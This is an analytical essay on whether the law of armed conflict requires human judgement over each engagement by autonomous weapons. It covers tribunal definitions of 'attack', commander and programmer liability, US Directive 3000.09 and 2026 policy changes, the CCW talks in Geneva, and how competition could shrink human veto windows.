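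Judgments collected by Case Matrix Network show that judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined "attack" in more than one way. One passage follows an ICRC commentary in which an attack is a specific military operation "limited in time and place". Another describes an attack as "a course of conduct involving the commission of acts of violence". This broader definition comes from cases about crimes against humanity, in which an attack can be a whole campaign against civilians. In *Kordić and Čerkez* (2001), the judges used Article 49's wording and held that it doesn't matter who used force first. The Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an "Attack" under the Law of Armed Conflict* warns against relying on Article 49 alone, because another branch of the law also uses the term.

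None of these cases required the judges to count the attacks a machine makes over several hours. No international court appears to have decided how to count them, or whether a person must judge each one, so the remaining arguments come from scholars.

The duty to suspend an attack slightly supports the longer reading, because an attack has to last some time before anyone can suspend it. But the duty also requires a response to new information during the attack, so even on the longer reading, a commander can't decide at launch and then stop paying attention.

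### The case that an earlier judgement is enough

Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, argue that the law requires human judgement, but not at the moment of firing. People can exercise that judgement when they set the values that limit what the weapon may do, and again when a commander decides to use the weapon in a particular place.

For example, a person might decide that destroying a tank generally justifies an expected loss of one civilian life, and the software would then hold fire if its estimate was higher. If the fighting died down until destroying a tank no longer justified any civilian deaths, the commander could not use a weapon with that fixed limit. Schmitt and Thurnher expect later systems to adjust the limit themselves, perhaps allowing more harm to destroy a group of tanks than a single one.

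Schmitt and Thurnher also recognise limits on this freedom. An army may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less harm to civilians, be at least as likely to succeed, and not put its operator at significant risk. They also say that relying on the weapon's values generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a person last set them, because life in the target area changes, but they don't specify a time limit.

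They add that looking at a target doesn't guarantee a good decision. In 1994, American F-15 pilots flew close to two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down.

Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, doubts that the law sets any minimum level of human control over weapons that learn. Hua thinks a blanket rule requiring approval before each attack, or an override at any time, could lead to more civilian deaths if machines became better than people at sparing civilians. Hua instead starts from Alan Schuller's test of whether it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with the law. Hua acknowledges that weapons that learn are hard to predict, so they may be the least likely to pass.

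### The case for a judgement close to the event

Opponents concentrate on proportionality. Heller quotes two of them in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Jarna Petman argues that people can weigh military advantage against harm to civilians only case by case. Peter Asaro argues that neither lives nor military objectives have fixed values, and that the people who make the judgement partly set those values. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves accept that military advantage depends on context. Destroying a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to collapse.

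Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, says in *IHL principle of precautions in attack* that armies can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm, but must take account of changes on the ground and confirm what they know about civilians before every attack. If every engagement is an attack, each one needs a new check, though not necessarily by a person.

Heller concedes that assessing military advantage will be difficult for machines. The comparison between that advantage and civilian harm is also hard to reduce to numbers, for example when an attack would destroy one tank and kill its four soldiers but also wreck vital civilian infrastructure. But Heller sees no reason to think that soldiers do better. A cruise missile, for instance, may fly for up to 15 minutes after launch, and civilians may arrive at the target in that time.

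Heller also cites an experiment in which trained shipboard air-defence officers judged how threatening aircraft were in six 18-minute scenarios. They gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions and ignored how reliable its source was. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. Heller concludes that people who program and activate weapons will usually judge better, because they have time to think before the fighting starts.

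But they still can't foresee who will be on the road hours later. Heller's evidence is a good reason to settle in advance how much civilian harm a target could justify, but it gives little reason to rely on an early judgement about who will be beside the target when it is attacked.

In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, the legal scholar Elliot Winter reports that most states and commentators want people to keep supervising these weapons. He gives good reasons for requiring supervision, such as the risk that biased training data will lead software to treat all men of military age as fighters, but they don't establish that existing law requires it.

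### Six vehicles in two hours

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack military trucks on a stretch of road between 14:00 and 16:00. She expects at most one civilian death from the whole patrol and reasonably considers that acceptable for cutting off the enemy's ammunition. At 15:00, people fleeing a village start using the road. The drone engages six vehicles.

| Engagement | Target | If each engagement is an attack | If the patrol is one attack |
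|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3, before 15:00 | Loaded ammunition trucks with nobody else nearby | Each needs verification, and each is probably lawful | The judgement at 14:00 covers them |
| 4, at 15:10 | A loaded ammunition truck with two civilians beside it | Needs its own weighing and might pass | The expected harm now exceeds the commander's estimate |
| 5, at 15:25 | An empty truck leaving the front, with two civilians beside it | Probably excessive | Might pass if the value of all the trucks outweighs the total harm |
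| 6, at 15:40 | A bus that the software mistakes for a truck | Only the software has checked this target | A mistake during an attack that was reasonable when it began |

In the fifth engagement, two civilian deaths are hard to justify for one empty truck, but under the longer reading they may seem less excessive because they are weighed against five destroyed trucks. Britain and several other states gave this approach some official support when they joined the Protocol, declaring that they would assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts.

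If the commander has a working link and learns about the refugees at 15:00, the two readings lead to much the same result. She must either reassess before any further attack or suspend the rest of the patrol.

Without a link, the readings lead to different conclusions. If the patrol was one attack and she could not have foreseen the refugees, she may have met her duties when she launched the drone. If there were six attacks, the last three took place without anyone considering who was on the road. Schmitt and Thurnher could reply that the software made the assessment using values a person had set. With a limit of one civilian death per truck, it would have held fire in the fourth and fifth engagements if it had detected the people and predicted that both would die, but it would still have attacked the bus.

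Therefore, even if each engagement counts as an attack, the law requires a human judgement each time only if it also requires a person, and not software, to make the assessment. Counting a longer period as one attack doesn't excuse a careless judgement at 14:00 either. If the village had been under fire all morning, the commander should have expected people to flee, and could have limited the patrol to 30 minutes.

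### What a commander must have known

An unlawful attack isn't always a crime. Heller explains that the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for direct responsibility. Customary law sometimes also accepts recklessness, which means knowing that a crime could result and going ahead anyway. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank isn't guilty of a war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent.

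A stricter standard applies to commanders whose subordinates commit crimes. They may be liable if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But this standard applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and most lawyers agree that a machine can't. If nobody foresaw that the software would mistake a bus for a truck, there may be no crime for the drone's commander to be liable for.

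Heller accepts that this leaves a gap, but replies that the same gap exists when a soldier makes an honest mistake. That is true, but one software flaw can repeat a mistake across a whole fleet. Commanders who know about the first such mistake will find it much harder to plead ignorance afterwards.

Critics also worry that programmers, manufacturers and officers will blame one another. Heller points to the Yugoslav tribunal's 2006 judgment against Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, in which the judges held that prosecutors needn't name the individual perpetrators if they can show that a unit under the commander's control was responsible. Appeals judges acquitted Orić in 2008, partly because the trial judges hadn't established that his subordinate was criminally responsible. Prosecutors therefore have to prove that a subordinate was guilty, even if they may not have to name that person.

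Scholars disagree about when programmers are liable. Schmitt and Thurnher think designers aren't liable unless they designed the weapon to commit war crimes. Heller thinks a programmer who knew that the software couldn't reliably tell police uniforms from military ones might be guilty of aiding a crime.

### The officer who had three seconds

Suppose the drone does have a link, and an officer sees the software mark the bus as a target three seconds before the last moment to object. The officer in the earlier example needed ten seconds to veto, even when already looking at the right track. This officer is probably not criminally liable, because he or she neither intended the attack on the bus nor understood in time what was happening. The army might still reprimand or dismiss the officer.

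Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation and responsibility, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The tactical director in the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18, whom an Army board wanted to reprimand, may have been in this position.

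It is fair to blame a supervisor for ignoring a mistake that they had enough time, information and authority to stop. This would apply to an officer who had 40 seconds and a clear picture of the bus but wasn't paying attention. If the officer had only three seconds, the blame belongs mainly to the people who designed the job.

Not all proposed rules for supervision protect against this. Winter cites a survey by Amanda Musco Eklund in which some proposals require that a person be able to intervene "at any point in time" and others require "sufficient time for deliberation". A stop button that always works would satisfy the first requirement even if the officer never had time to understand what the weapon was doing.

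### Blame for switching the weapon on

One reply to the crumple-zone worry is to look for a culpable decision made before the last few seconds. Schmitt and Thurnher say that someone who uses a weapon where civilians and fighters are mixed together, knowing it can't tell them apart, commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. A superior who ordered this, or knew about it and did nothing, is also liable. Similarly, if the commander knew that engineers had tested the drone only on roads without civilian traffic, and that refugees were using the road, activating the drone would be culpable even if nobody could have vetoed the attack on the bus.

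This reply is weaker if the commander never learned the weapon's limits. Commanders can be liable for failing to stop subordinates' crimes that they should have known about, but the "should have known" standard doesn't generally apply to war crimes a person commits directly. An army could partly close this gap by making it a disciplinary offence to activate a weapon without reading its test results.

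It is also unclear how likely a mistake must be before a commander counts as knowing that it will happen. In the earlier illustration of preset limits, a two-hour patrol had a 33% chance of at least one wrong engagement, which is a serious risk but far from a certainty. If the commander orders 20 such patrols, the expected number of wrong engagements is eight, and the chance of at least one is more than 99.9%.

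Knowing that some mistakes will happen isn't a crime in itself, since any army that carries out many bombings expects some. A prosecutor would still have to show that the attacks were indiscriminate or the expected harm excessive. But a commander who says that one judgement covered all 20 patrols can't easily claim not to have expected any wrong engagements.

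## What governments require, and whether competition is loosening it

Lawyers disagree about whether the law of armed conflict requires a person to judge each engagement, so in practice the rules come mostly from governments' own policies. A defence ministry can rewrite its policy in months and might not publish it. Treaty talks are slower and more public, but a single government can delay them.

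### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each engagement. It also doesn't define "appropriate", so the level can differ between a ship's gun and a drone that hunts for trucks.

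The approval procedure is more specific. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Among other things, the officials must verify that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intends. Before fielding, they must also verify that someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. Substantial later changes to its algorithms or intended targets may require a new review.

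The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships are exempt from the review, and so are those that defend drones and uncrewed boats on operations. The exemption for uncrewed craft is harder to justify, because waiting too long to fire risks equipment rather than a crew, and the approaching object may have people aboard.

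The directive sets no minimum time for a human decision, so designers can shorten the time a person has to veto an attack, provided that officials still consider the likely damage acceptable. The directive also allows a weapon to patrol for longer and over a wider area if the commander intends it to.

### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. The memorandum justifies this partly by accusing America's competitors of using AI and autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight.

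The memorandum also requires testing, and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An officer who stops a gun after its first wrong shot has that ability, and an engineer who repairs the software a week later may have it too. But the definition covers all national security uses of AI, most of which don't involve firing weapons, so it needn't replace the directive's stricter wording.

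*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses a policy that places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. This fits the view that commanders answer for their weapons, but it also means that the military, which is under pressure to field weapons quickly, will do most of the checking.

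Congress can still ask questions, as Senator Ruben Gallego did in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He warned that a rushed update could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians in countries that host American forces. An adversary might also trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack to get the host country to restrict American bases or flights. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent this and whether the Pentagon had assessed the danger.

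The Pentagon had not released the update by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, and there was no sign of a public version by early December. The delay doesn't show whether the rules are becoming looser or stricter. Officials may have finished the update without publishing it, or may still disagree about it.

### From starting an attack to watching one

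The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. The text isn't public, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's report. The doctrine describes an expected shift from today's systems, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

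On the ten-level scale that engineers use, this would be a move from level 5, where the computer needs approval, to level 6 or beyond. But these passages come from a new chapter about the future of targeting, and they don't authorise any particular weapon. The same doctrine adds material on reducing civilian harm and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for the moral and legal problems of relying on AI, though it doesn't supply them.

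A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. The first assurance depends on which decisions count as critical. If only switching a weapon to automatic counts, a person could be in the loop for that decision and for none of the engagements that follow. The second assurance is more specific, but it seems inconsistent with the use of automatic weapons such as the Phalanx gun, unless the official meant only newer kinds of AI. Both assurances describe current practice, so they don't contradict a doctrine about the future.

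The Pentagon is also reorganising to field many more uncrewed weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, the Defense Secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

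The new command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed forces quickly and at scale. The rules on human judgement stay the same, but this mission could affect how well people can follow them. If the number of weapons grows faster than the number of trained supervisors, each supervisor will have more engagements to watch. The memo also directs the services to create career fields for robotics, which might produce more supervisors and keep them in the job long enough to become good at it.

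### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss possible elements of an agreement, and adopted a text by consensus on 4 September 2026.

At a meeting the following week, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, listed what the experts had agreed, according to an unofficial automatic transcript (the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). The text requires control and human judgement to ensure that these weapons comply with the law, and calls for measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability.

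According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch had explained on the last day of talks that the text covers weapons based on what they can do, regardless of what their makers designed them to do. A drone that can find and attack its own targets would count even if its owner called it a surveillance drone. So would a weapon that chooses its targets from a category set by its users, such as a model of tank. This is close to the Pentagon's distinction between a type of target and a particular formation.

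The text changed a good deal before its adoption. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS and based on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. Human Rights Watch identified further losses. The December 2025 wording comes from the experts' working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025).

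| Subject | Earlier wording or provision | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Targets that AI identifies | A person reviews them before an attack | Provision removed |
| How the weapon behaves | Predictably and reliably | Both words removed; people must be able to understand its use and expected effects |
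| Ethics | Users take ethical considerations into account | Provision removed |
| Explaining a decision | Explainability and traceability | Both removed; some measures on accountability remain |

The change in the human role could be less important than it looks. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier word order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. Losing the review of targets matters more, because that provision dealt directly with software that proposes targets for people to approve. Roth describes the provision only as weakened.

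The State Department and the Russian foreign ministry didn't answer the Post's questions. Austria's delegate partly supported the Post's account, complaining that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs and made fundamental changes at the last minute, but didn't name those delegations. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

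Governments can agree on "control" because they mean different things by it. Russia told the September meeting that human control was important for obeying the law, but that each state should decide what form it takes. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Turkey said for the record that the text shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct human control at every stage of a weapon's use. Under Turkey's interpretation, preset limits could be enough. China supported developing rules by consensus, in a short statement that didn't mention human control. Britain wanted a new mandate that could win broad support, and Austria wanted negotiations on a binding protocol.

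Ukraine was among the states that supported or were willing to accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), and it has more recent experience of these weapons than most states. Wanting a treaty doesn't prevent a state from developing the weapons while its enemy is developing them too.

Member states met again from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several meetings were also cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure.

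The delegates reached a compromise early on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) explains that experts have two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The mandate is stronger than an agreement to keep talking, but any state that opposed binding rules can still block them in 2028.

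### How a veto can shrink while the officer stays

Neither the directive nor the Geneva text sets a minimum time for a person to object. A government could therefore keep a supervisor in every control room while giving them less and less time to intervene.

Suppose two rival navies use armed uncrewed boats, and each boat waits 30 seconds for an officer's objection before attacking. At every yearly review, staff on both sides worry that the other navy's boats will fire first, so they cut the wait by a fifth. After one cut it is 24 seconds, which leaves no margin for the busy officer in the earlier example. After five cuts it is 9.8 seconds, which is too short even for an officer already looking at the right target. Both navies still have an officer with a veto, and nobody has decided to remove human control.

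An envelope can widen in the same gradual way. The earlier example weapon searched 20 square kilometres for 30 minutes and had about a 10% chance of making at least one wrong attack. If commanders increase both the area and the time by a quarter three times, it searches 39 square kilometres for 59 minutes, and the chance rises to about 32%. A commander can also weaken a veto by giving an officer more weapons to supervise, without changing any setting on the weapons.

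This kind of race happens only when firing first brings an advantage. That is the case when two groups of armed boats detect each other at the same moment, but mostly not when a warship is defending itself against missiles. The warship has less time to respond when missiles fly faster, stay hidden longer or arrive in larger numbers, and it would face those problems even if the enemy had a person approve every launch.

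Fear of what a rival might do can be enough to start a race. A navy usually can't see how long its opponent's officers have to object to an engagement. If each side wrongly believes that the other has cut that time to five seconds, both may cut their own to match, making the mistaken beliefs true.

### Whether rivalry is the cause

In a joint statement quoted in PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC describe a race towards greater autonomy as "already well underway". The American memorandum and targeting doctrine both cite adversaries as a reason to move faster. These documents show that officials find the argument persuasive, but they don't show that any navy or army has given operators less time to veto an engagement because of it.

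Ukraine provides better evidence of how competition affects human control. When enemy jamming cuts the link to a drone with terminal guidance, the operator can no longer veto the attack in its last seconds. But in most reported cases an operator still chooses the target, so the pressure has so far weakened the veto more than it has weakened human target selection.

Other cases suggest that supervision can weaken without an arms race. In Gaza, commanders allegedly pressed their own officers to hurry. The US Army became less cautious about Patriot's automatic mode because of its apparent success in 1991. A treaty that reassured rivals about each other would do little to solve either problem.

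Wargames could help separate these causes. Researchers could vary what the same officers believe about an opponent's speed and record how much review time they give up. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that wargames were among the sources for the new doctrine, but that doesn't show whether the players who kept human approval lost.

### When armed forces tighten control

Competition does not always loosen human control over weapons. Armed forces have also tightened it during wars, as when the US Air Force restricted Patriot in 2003 and the Royal Air Force asked for a Brimstone missile with human target selection.

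Fear of hitting one's own side is probably the strongest restraint, but it has limits. Suppose that halving the time a human has to veto an attack lets an army destroy ten more targets in every 1,000 engagements, but adds two mistaken attacks.

- If the mistakes kill the army's own pilots, its commanders might give up 20 targets to avoid each one. The shorter window then costs them the equivalent of 40 targets and gains them ten, so they keep the longer one.
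- If the mistakes kill strangers, and the commanders would give up only two targets to avoid each death, the cost is four and the gain is still ten. They shorten the window.

Here each mistake kills one person. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that supervision will last longer in crowded airspace, where an army's own aircraft are at risk, than on a road behind enemy lines. Civilians in friendly countries have some of this protection too because, as Gallego's warning about bases implies, their deaths could deprive the United States of something it needs. Civilians in enemy territory have to rely more on the law, public opinion and the conscience of the people setting the limits.

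The remaining rules also make it somewhat harder for competition to loosen human control. The 2023 directive's senior review lets officials refuse a weapon before anyone depends on it. In Geneva, even the governments that oppose a treaty accepted that lawful use requires control and human judgement, so critics can now ask them how a particular weapon meets that standard.

An agreed minimum veto window could in principle stop two rivals from shortening their own windows in response to each other, but it would be difficult to verify. Investigators in Ukraine could see that Russian drones had no antenna for contacting an operator, but the wreckage of a supervised drone wouldn't show how many seconds its operator had to object. A navy could also change that setting as soon as inspectors left. Requiring certain weapons to carry a working link to an operator would be easier to check, although a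 link doesn't ensure that the operator has time to use it.
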